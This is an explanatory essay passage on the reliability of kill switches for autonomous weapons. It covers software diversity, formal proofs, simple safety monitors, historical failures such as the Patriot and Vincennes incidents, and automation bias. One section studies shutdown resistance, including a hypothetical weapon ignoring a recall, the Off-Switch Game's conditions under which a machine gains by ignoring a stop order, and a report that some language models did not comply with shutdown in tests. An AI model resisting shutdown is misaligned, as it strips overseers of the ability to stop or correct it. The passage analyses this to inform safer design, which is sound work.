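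Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already pointed out that they studied only one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they did not claim that extra versions are useless. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini later found clear evidence that several versions are somewhat more reliable than one.

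A repeat of the experiment with AI programmers supports both points. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had the same geometric error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a row, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

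Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one bad program had failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the individual failures. A majority can easily outvote one bad program, and the worst group of three failed only 419 times. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, so those errors remained.

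Nobody should estimate a kill switch's reliability by multiplying two failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent. Suppose the main program and the backup each fail on one mission in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail on one mission in a million. But if the backup fails in a tenth of the cases that defeat the main program, both will fail on one mission in 10,000, or 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli add that tests cannot rule out such a link at very low failure rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

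A backup is more likely to be independent if it has a different and easier task. Two programs that recognise tanks may both mistake the same tractor for a tank, but a timer that cuts the power after an hour works without identifying objects.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics go further and say that mathematics forbids anyone to prove software safe. They are referring to Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. It states that, for any question about a program's behaviour, such as whether it will ever send a firing signal, no single method can answer correctly for every possible program unless the answer is the same for all of them.

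No checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether that program will ever fire a weapon. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would fire if the checker predicted that it wouldn't, and would never fire if the checker predicted that it would, so the checker would be wrong either way.

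Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, apply a closely related result to robots. In their main example, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch. A robot with all the code and unlimited time must release her if the software is harmless, or detain her if it could ever send a train onto a track where people are working. They prove that no robot can decide correctly for every program she might have written, even if she truthfully promises that her program always finishes quickly. In a military version, armed drones inspect the autopilots of road convoys and may attack only the convoys whose software is malicious.

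The theorem concerns every possible program, including those written to be impossible to analyse, but a weapon's maker has to understand only one and can choose to write it plainly. A program that reads a clock, compares the time with a limit and opens a switch is easy to analyse. Englert and colleagues accept that the question can be decided for many individual programs, and they do not claim that people would do better than robots in their examples. They support a ban on autonomous weapons, but recommend that if such weapons exist, the law should require their makers to supply a specification and a proof that a computer can check, which would be pointless if such proofs were impossible.

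The theorem rules out a general inspector that examines any program loaded into a weapon and infallibly certifies it as safe, but a safeguard can still monitor what the weapon does. For example, a device that cuts the firing circuit whenever the weapon leaves its permitted area doesn't need to predict anything about the main program.

### Proofs of working software

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that the set of such problems was "now empty". The best evidence of progress since then is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. It shares out a computer's memory and keeps programs from interfering with one another.

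The kernel has 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 in assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, proved that 7,500 of the lines in C do what the specification requires. People wrote the 200,000-line proof, and a computer checked every step. The project took about 25 person-years, including the research and the new tools it required.

This is about 15 times as much code as researchers were verifying when Parnas dismissed proof as a remedy for SDI, but less than a thousandth of 10 million lines. At the same rate, verifying 10 million lines would take about 29,000 person-years, and probably more.

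Every proof rests on assumptions. The article *seL4* says the proof for the C version assumes that the compiler (which translates the program for the machine), the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the computer are all correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that removes the assumption about the compiler by covering the instructions the machine runs. It also describes proofs that the kernel enforces its rules on which programs may use which resources. The proofs still assume that the hardware is correct, and users may still expect something the specification does not mention.

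There is some measured evidence that such proofs prevent errors. The seL4 project cites researchers who tested compilers with randomly generated programs. In about six years of computer time, they found no case in which CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, produced wrong code. They found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

DARPA tested these methods on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers used seL4 to separate the software needed for flight from less critical programs on the same computer. A team of professional hackers, given control of one of the less critical programs, then tried and failed to reach the flight controls.

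With this kind of separation, a weapon's stop function might still work after an intruder has taken over its main program. But the failed attack is only test evidence, limited by one team's skill and time. The proof covered the separation between programs and did not show that every program was correct. The helicopter also did not have to choose targets.

Artificial intelligence could greatly reduce the work of producing proofs. Language models can now write proofs for many small programs, and a separate checker rejects any step that does not follow. Engineers therefore need to trust only the checker, which is a much smaller program than the model, and the specification. If a model also writes the specification, it may state the wrong requirement and then correctly prove that the program meets it. Ron and colleagues found geometry mistakes that models shared, which suggests that asking a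 second model would not always reveal the problem.

Even if proofs took less work, they would not cover target recognition, the part of an autonomous weapon that causes most concern, because nobody can write an exact specification for recognising a tank. Researchers can prove narrower facts about software that learned from examples, for instance that slightly brightening a particular picture will not change the result, but such a proof doesn't show that the result was right.

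### A small monitor that can overrule the controller

The strongest reply to the critics is that even if the main program will always be too complex to verify, designers can leave it unproved and add a much simpler monitor that can prevent it from attacking. Littlewood and Strigini recommended this approach for dangerous systems in general. They advised engineers to put safety-critical functions into separate, simple units and to make safety monitors as independent of the main controls as possible. Johnson and Butler similarly argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only if engineers design a system with the proof in mind.

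On an armed drone, the main program would search for targets and ask to fire. The monitor would control the electrical circuit that arms the warhead, and would keep it closed only while all of these conditions hold:

- The time limit has not passed.
- The drone is inside its permitted area.
- No valid stop order has arrived.
- The monitor's own self-checks are normal.

Four true-or-false conditions have only 16 combinations, so engineers can test every one. Evaluating the conditions takes a little more code, such as the arithmetic that decides whether a position lies inside a boundary, but still far less than the 7,500 lines of seL4 that researchers proved correct. The circuit would open if the signal stopped or the power failed, so the monitor could fail in many ways without allowing an attack.

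Railways have long used the same principle. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish system in which two programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if the programs disagree. The equivalent for a weapon is to hold its fire. This protects people near the target but can endanger the weapon's owner, because a ship whose defences shut down during a missile attack may sink.

Rare use also makes a stop function easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives an input only once a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, they could check even the airliner standard in about 16 days. They noted that few real-time systems receive inputs so rarely, since a flight computer handles ten or more a second, but the software that receives stop orders might. At ten simulated orders a second, 30,000 trials would take less than an hour, and if all succeeded they would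 show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The position check is harder to test this way because it runs continuously.

What a proof of the monitor can guarantee differs from rule to rule, and each guarantee leaves something to the world outside the program.

| Rule | What a proof can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The circuit opens once the clock reaches the limit. | Whether the clock is right and the limit short enough |
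| Permitted area | The circuit opens if the reported position is outside the boundary. | Whether the reported position is true, and who else is inside the boundary |
| Stop order | The circuit opens if a valid order reaches the monitor. | Whether anyone sends the order and whether it arrives in time |
| No attacks on civilians | Nothing comparable, because nobody can state the rule exactly enough. | Whether the main program has recognised the target correctly |

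A proof about the software also depends on the hardware. A switch that welds shut will keep the warhead armed whatever the software does. If the monitor takes its position from the same satellite receiver as the main program, one false signal will give both the wrong position. If both run on one computer, an overheated chip can stop both, even if the kernel separating them has been proved correct. A separate monitor therefore needs its own processor, power supply and, ideally, a different way of measuring position.

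Designers will also be tempted to add features to the monitor. Littlewood and Strigini observed that engineers who turn to software for reliability often use its flexibility to build a more complex product. They also noted that armed forces accept lower safety standards than civilian users because they need sophisticated designs to protect them from the enemy, even though simple designs are safer from faults. Letting a monitor receive new boundaries in flight makes it more useful, but also gives an intruder a way to change those boundaries.

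Even a perfect monitor can stop only the mistakes its rules describe. Suppose the main program makes a dangerous mistake on one mission in 1,000, and 60 per cent of these mistakes take the drone outside its permitted area or time. The monitor would prevent those, leaving a dangerous mistake on one mission in 2,500. Better proofs could not reduce that figure. Designers would have to make the monitor recognise wrong targets within the permitted area and time, which would require the same kind of unprovable software as the main program.

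## Circumstances the designers did not foresee

Critics of autonomous weapons worry as much about situations that designers left out of the specification as about errors in the code. These gaps also matter for a kill switch, because engineers can build automatic limits only against dangers they have thought of.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was guarding the nearby air base but never fired at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

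A Patriot's radar first searches a wide area. When it finds an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and examines only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a target. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the radar last detected it.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimals, and the computer had only 24 binary digits to hold it. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, it stored 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), or about 0.0999999046. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. There are 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours, which makes a total error of about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far this moved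 the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could no longer track a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous operation, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. GAO's distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the lower speed GAO gives elsewhere, the radar's range gate would have shifted by about 575 metres after 100 hours, still far too much to track the missile.

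Crews did not use the Patriot as its engineers had assumed they would. The engineers had designed it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 in Europe, and to move after a few hours so that the enemy could not find it. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and ran for days, against missiles flying at about Mach 5. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a crew that knew about the problem could have avoided it.

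The Army had some warning. On 11 February, data that Israeli crews had recorded from their own Patriots showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared that these might shut the system down. Army officials assumed that other crews did not run their Patriots for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but did not reach the battery in time.

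The Dhahran failure involved an ordinary coding error as well as an unexpected situation. Skeel pointed out that tracking depends on the difference between two times, so if both are slightly short, the errors almost cancel. They stopped cancelling because programmers adapting the Patriot to faster missiles had added a more accurate conversion routine. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, and the programmers missed some of them, so the computer subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one. This mistake would have done little harm in a battery that restarted every few hours, as the designers had expected.

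A stop order could not have helped, because this Patriot failed to fire, unlike those that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The faulty clock would have been accurate enough for a self-destruct timer, which would have gone off a third of a second late after four days.

### The moon and the date line

The warning radar in Smith's example stood at Thule in Greenland, and its designers had thought about false alarms. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, lists what the service asked for in 1957, including a radar that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but the list does not mention the moon. On 5 October 1960, a few days after the radar began operating, the rising moon set off the highest alarm level at the command centre in Colorado. According to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, the signals indicated a Soviet attack with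 99.9 per cent certainty.

Ray writes that the staff treated the alarm as false because the system did not predict where any missiles would land. Some of the other accounts that Wright compared describe a sense of panic. Engineers soon kept the moon's echoes out of the computer, but more false alarms followed, first from vehicles and test equipment near the radar and then from satellites and their debris. Engineers fixed each cause after it appeared. They could work this way because a person stood between the alarm and any response and had a second piece of information to check it against. An autonomous weapon that fired on the first signal would have neither safeguard.

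In February 2007, F-22 fighters on their first overseas deployment lost their navigation systems and some of their communications as they crossed the International Date Line on the way from Hawaii to Japan. Several pilots tried and failed to restart their computers, and the aircraft flew back to Hawaii with the help of refuelling tankers, according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007). Engineers found the fault within hours and corrected it within days. Reports put the number of aircraft at six, eight or twelve. The Air Force would confirm to FlightGlobal only that the navigation software had a problem.

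Everybody knew where the date line was, but, as Scharre notes, testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. The aircraft ran the same program, so one fault disabled several of them on the same flight. This kind of common-cause failure could also affect a kill switch. A drone that loses its position cannot determine whether it has left its permitted area, so the simple monitor described in the previous section would have to treat a missing position as a reason to open the firing circuit.

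### Judging which facts matter

Once engineers know that the moon or the date line can cause a failure, they can add it to a list of circumstances the software must handle. In a crowded place that list would be enormous, and the weapon would also have to work out which items matter at a given moment. Philosophers call this the frame problem. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, applied it to Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor".

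He explains the problem with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot must fetch a battery from a room that contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and explodes. Engineers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still deducing that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can separate relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but it runs out of time while identifying all the irrelevant ones.

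A weapon with an ethical governor could fail in the same ways, by acting rashly or by calculating for too long. In one of Arkin's simulated missions, a drone finds an enemy convoy close to a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi, and the governor decides whether it may attack. Klincewicz objects that the example takes for granted the difficult task of interpreting the scene. A real drone receives only sensor readings. It has to recognize a hospital and a taxi from those readings, which he calls the representation problem, and then determine that they matter to the decision when a nearby tree does not.

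He concludes that hacking is a danger because software that could make such judgments would be extremely complex, and complex software has many errors that intruders can exploit to take over the weapon. He is much less worried about accidents because he expects armed forces to find and remove most of the errors that cause them.

The claim that complexity makes weapons vulnerable to hacking is open to question. The failed attack on DARPA's helicopter, described earlier, suggests that a small, proven kernel can contain an intruder even if other programs have errors. Klincewicz also concedes that he assumes, without a full defence, that hacked weapons would do significantly more harm than soldiers who break the rules.

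The frame problem is much less serious for a weapon in a narrow setting, where people have worked out beforehand which facts are relevant. A chess program does not have to work out whether the colour of the walls matters, because the rules define every possible move. Scharre thought in 2016 that autonomous weapons could probably operate lawfully against military vehicles, or undersea where there are no civilians, if their users limited them tightly in time and space. Klincewicz similarly suggests that a weapon with no communication links, which hackers could hardly reach, might suit an open desert or a body of water. But such a weapon could not receive stop orders either, so its users would have to depend on built-in limits.

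Even simple surroundings can contain surprises. The Thule radar watched the Arctic sky for missiles, and the battery at Dhahran guarded one air base, mostly against one type of missile. Both had far less to deal with than a drone over a town, yet they encountered things their designers had not planned for. Someone also has to keep the surroundings simple after launch. If a commander clears civilian ships from a stretch of sea and sends a weapon to patrol it for six hours, a fishing boat could stray in during the fourth hour, and the weapon would have no instructions for dealing with it.

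### Recognition learned from examples

The Patriot and the F-22 followed written instructions, so engineers could find and change the faulty ones. Software trained to recognise targets is harder to correct. Its developers collect pictures with labels such as "tank" or "lorry", and a training program adjusts the software's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. The developers use these labelled pictures in place of a full specification, so the right answer is defined only for the pictures they collected.

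If the recognition software mistakes a tractor for a tank, engineers may be unable to trace the error to a cause, because it results from the combined effect of a great many numbers that mean nothing individually. They can add pictures of tractors and retrain the software. This may fix the error, but it can also change how the software classifies other vehicles, so the engineers have to repeat their tests.

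Developers commonly split one collection of pictures at random, using one part to train such software and the other to test it, as Colijn and Podar (2025) explain in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A high score therefore shows that the software can handle more pictures of the same kind, but not what will happen when the surroundings change or, to take their example, when soldiers change their uniforms.

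A buyer who sees only standard test results may think two image recognisers are equally good when one is much worse at handling unusual images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared two recognisers that each scored 76.2 per cent on a standard collection of photographs. On a second collection, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, one scored 72.3 per cent and the other 32.6 per cent.

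The better recogniser was trained on a much larger and more varied set of pictures, so wider training clearly helps, but it does not remove the weakness. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked leading AI models to count the stripes or other parts. The models were right about 17 per cent of the time on average, and most of their wrong answers gave the number in the familiar version. Newer models may do better, and counting stripes is a different task from finding tanks. Still, camouflage and decoys work by changing or copying familiar features of the enemy's choosing.

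Designers might guard against such mistakes by having the weapon hold fire unless the software is very confident. This works only if confidence falls when the software is wrong. Scharre describes an experiment in which researchers showed image-recognition networks pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The networks identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. A rule that required 99 per cent confidence would have accepted those answers.

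Scharre worries that people cannot predict mistakes so unlike their own, but a supervisor may find such mistakes easy to catch. Anyone looking at the camera picture would see at once that a patch of static is not a tank, whereas the civilian radar in the harbour, described earlier, looks exactly like a proper target. Human supervision is therefore more useful against the strangest errors of learned software than against plausible ones, provided that the supervisor has the picture and enough time to look at it.

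### Whether a learning machine would accept being stopped

Some learning programs choose a series of actions to achieve a goal or earn a high score. A machine running such a program might work against its own kill switch, even without any wish to survive. It cannot reach its goal once someone has turned it off, so a plan that keeps it running could score higher.

Colijn and Podar claim that autonomous weapons may resist shutdown in this way. They imagine a unit with orders to "defend at all costs" that treats a recall as contrary to its objective and carries on, but they offer no test of a weapon to support this scenario.

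Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) examined in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine would have a reason to accept being stopped. Their machine is considering an act whose value to a person is U. It does not know U, but it has an estimate of how likely each value is. If it acts at once, the expected value is E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also wait and let the person decide. A rational person who knows U will allow the act if U is positive and stop the machine if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, it follows that

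E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative. Suppose a drone calculates a 95 per cent chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher, whose destruction is worth 10, and a 5 per cent chance that it is an ambulance, whose destruction is worth −100. Attacking at once has an expected value of 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. If the drone waits, the person allows the attack if the vehicle is a launcher and prevents it if the vehicle is an ambulance, which raises the expected value to 9.5, a gain of 5 that comes entirely from the drone's uncertainty.

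The result depends on the person deciding well. If the person chooses wrongly in a fraction e of cases, whatever the vehicle is, waiting is worth 9.5 − 14.5e. Once e exceeds about 34 per cent, the drone does better by attacking at once. The same is true if the launcher is about to fire and the delay reduces the value of waiting by more than 5.

A machine that is certain gains nothing by waiting. If the drone is sure that the vehicle is a launcher, attacking and waiting are both worth 10. If it also calculates that the person wrongly stops one attack in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and the drone scores higher by ignoring the switch. This limitation is serious in cases that designers fail to foresee, because the machine's uncertainty can protect people only from possibilities that its model includes. If the designers never thought of ambulances, the drone may assign no probability to the vehicle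 being one and be certain when it should be in doubt.

The argument also assumes that the machine is trying to maximise what the person values. Designers would have to build in that aim, and a drone trained to score as many hits as possible has a different one. For such a drone, a stop order contains no useful information about U, and obeying it only lowers the score. A penalty for disobedience could change this, but the designers would have to make it large enough for every situation.

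In tests, some language models did not always comply with shutdown. Nobody has shown this for fielded weapons. Many of those follow simple written rules, and software that only labels pictures does not plan its actions, so it cannot work around a stop order. With a more capable machine, designers would not have to rely on its incentives if it had a separate firing circuit like the one described earlier, as long as the main program could not alter or bypass that circuit.

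## Whether a person notices and decides in time

A separate firing circuit can act on a stop order only if somebody sends one. That person must notice that the weapon is misbehaving and then decide to stop it, often within seconds and while doing other work. Trained crews have failed at this in war, although people have also caught some extremely dangerous computer errors.

### How many attacks come before the stop

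Suppose a faulty weapon makes r attacks per second, and T seconds pass between the start of the fault and the moment a stop order takes effect. If the weapon carries M shots, then

attacks before the stop ≈ r × T, up to a maximum of M.

Suppose the operator takes eight seconds to notice the fault and four to decide, and the order takes two seconds to arrive and work, for a total delay of 14 seconds. A weapon that attacks every two seconds makes seven attacks in that time, or four if it carries only four shots. A weapon that attacks every ten minutes has about 1 chance in 43 of attacking before the order takes effect.

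A slow weapon gives the operator time to prevent a wrongful attack only if something else reveals the fault first, such as a wrong turn on a map display. If the first sign is an attack on a bus, the operator can prevent only later attacks. A kill switch is no help at that point if the weapon is a drone that explodes on its target, because it can attack only once.

In this example, making the radio link one second faster prevents half an attack, while halving the time needed to notice the fault prevents two attacks. A fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and respond, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a *Technology and Society* article by a former US Navy fighter pilot turned robotics professor. Reflexes matter little compared with working out what has gone wrong, which can take far longer. Scharre describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile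 Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was shut and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A repair tag had covered one indicator light, and another light had failed.

A weapon that attacked every two seconds could make 240 attacks in eight minutes, though it would probably run out of ammunition before then. Even a weapon that attacked every ten minutes could make 14 attacks in two hours and 20 minutes. Most weapons are simpler than a nuclear plant, but their operators, like plant operators, depend on instruments that may be wrong.

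### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, about 60 American and allied Patriot batteries guarded against ballistic missiles. They engaged nine missiles, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot battery's computer misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an automatic "friend or foe" query but received no answer,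 because the Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

This battery could not fire without a person's approval, so the crew could have prevented the attack by doing nothing. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because its flight path was changing. But if the computer's classification had been correct, waiting could have killed the crew. They also had little other information. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays its computers' conclusions as icons. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over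 the world and were broad enough to include a descending aircraft. American investigators found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before the system could fire. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this precaution failed. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile. Its seeker apparently picked up a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and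 the interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot.

Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, so they had a kill switch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not using it. Hawley considered this unfair and doubted that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. From their point of view, the system had detected a ballistic missile and fired at it, as it was supposed to.

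Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced both accidents to decisions made long before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Their instructors taught routine drills and a habit of "trusting the system without question". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Pentagon had spent $3 billion since 1991 on Patriot's ability to destroy ballistic missiles, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

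Human supervision did not prevent the first wrong shot, but people could halt the system afterwards. Scharre argues that a Patriot nobody could stop might have shot down many more aircraft, since the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. This is plausible, although nobody can test it. The halt was slow, however. A day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked on to him, and the F/A-18 was shot down about ten days after the Tornado. The Air Force then forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that war. The order largely removed the protection Patriot provided, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain permission, but by luck Iraq fired no more of them.

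### When people misread correct data

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread largely correct data, whereas the Patriot crews had trusted a computer that was wrong. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Sailors nevertheless reported a fighter descending towards them. The captain had a little under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

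The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led sailors to distort what they saw. The airliner's own record was correct, but the software error that Fleischman blamed may have contributed by leading someone to look up another aircraft's record. A person who overrules a weapon's computer will therefore not necessarily improve the outcome.

People also make such mistakes when no automated system is advising them. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. According to Technology and Society, one controller on a surveillance aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on board, who was talking to the fighter pilots, did not know this.

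*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, examines the Vincennes case and two later airliner shootdowns, over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. After the Tehran shootdown, which killed 176 people, an Iranian commander said that the operator had lost contact with his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

### Experiments on trust and attention

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. It can lead people to miss a problem that the machine did not report, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

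In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured how often people miss a problem when a computer fails to warn them about it. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task, and half of them had a computer that usually warned them when an instrument needed attention. When the computer failed to warn them, these students responded to 59 per cent of the events, while students without the computer responded to 97 per cent of the same events. Both groups had instruments that showed the problem correctly.

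In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), a total of 558 people briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to identify one of the images without its mark and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

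Professional knowledge does not always protect people from a machine's errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All of them were free to ignore the advice. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others, whose advice was sound.

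People also become less attentive during a long watch. In Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. The head of the Army's air-defence school told Hawley that a Patriot crew's shift was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

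A machine that performs steadily can make its supervisor less alert. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 people fly a simulator while an automatic system watched the engines and occasionally missed a fault. People noticed 82 per cent of the faults the system missed when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when its reliability stayed constant.

These figures show how a supervisor's inattention can cancel part of the gain from better software. Suppose a weapon malfunctions on 1 mission in 100, and its operators, who have learned to distrust it, catch 82 per cent of the malfunctions. In 10,000 missions, 18 malfunctions go unstopped. Engineers then reduce the rate to 1 in 1,000, and the operators relax and catch only 33 per cent. About seven malfunctions now go unstopped, a reduction by a factor of less than three, although the weapon malfunctions a tenth as often.

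The laboratory studies tested students and volunteers rather than soldiers, and the doctors were not under fire. Danger might sharpen a crew's attention, but the Vincennes case suggests that it can also distort what people perceive. Training people to deal with the machine's errors should help, and after 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

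### False alarms that people caught

The best evidence for human judgement comes from nuclear warning systems. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, found nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false, though fighters had already taken off.

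On 3 June 1980, the display at the headquarters of the American bomber force showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then more. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers found that the warning sensors had detected nothing. Borning explains that a faulty chip had put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had less information to check a warning against. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. His instructions were to report an attack to his superiors. Petrov thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction instead. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Scharre acknowledges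 that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a report of a real attack.

The warning systems could not launch missiles, so these people did not have to stop a launch. If Petrov had frozen, his computer would not have started a war. Suppose operators fail to decide in time in one alarm in ten. None of those alarms leads to an attack if the system needs approval, but all of them do if the weapon proceeds unless stopped. Petrov's decision is therefore much better evidence for keeping a person in the loop, where they must approve an attack, than for putting one on the loop, where they must step in to stop it.

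### What separated the successes from the failures

The table compares these cases with the American crew who spared a church during the Kosovo campaign.

| Case | Time to decide | Evidence apart from the computer's conclusion | If nobody acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo church, 1999 | About 9 seconds | Live picture of the target | The weapon hit | Church spared |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Very little | No shot | 2 killed |
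| F/A-18, 2003 | The interceptor's flight time | None that the crew recognised | The missile flew on | 1 killed |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under 4 minutes | Correct flight data, which sailors misread | No shot | 290 killed |
| US false alarms, 1979 and 1980 | A few minutes | Direct reports from satellites and radars | No launch | Errors caught |
| Petrov, 1983 | A few minutes | The implausibly small attack | No launch | Error caught |

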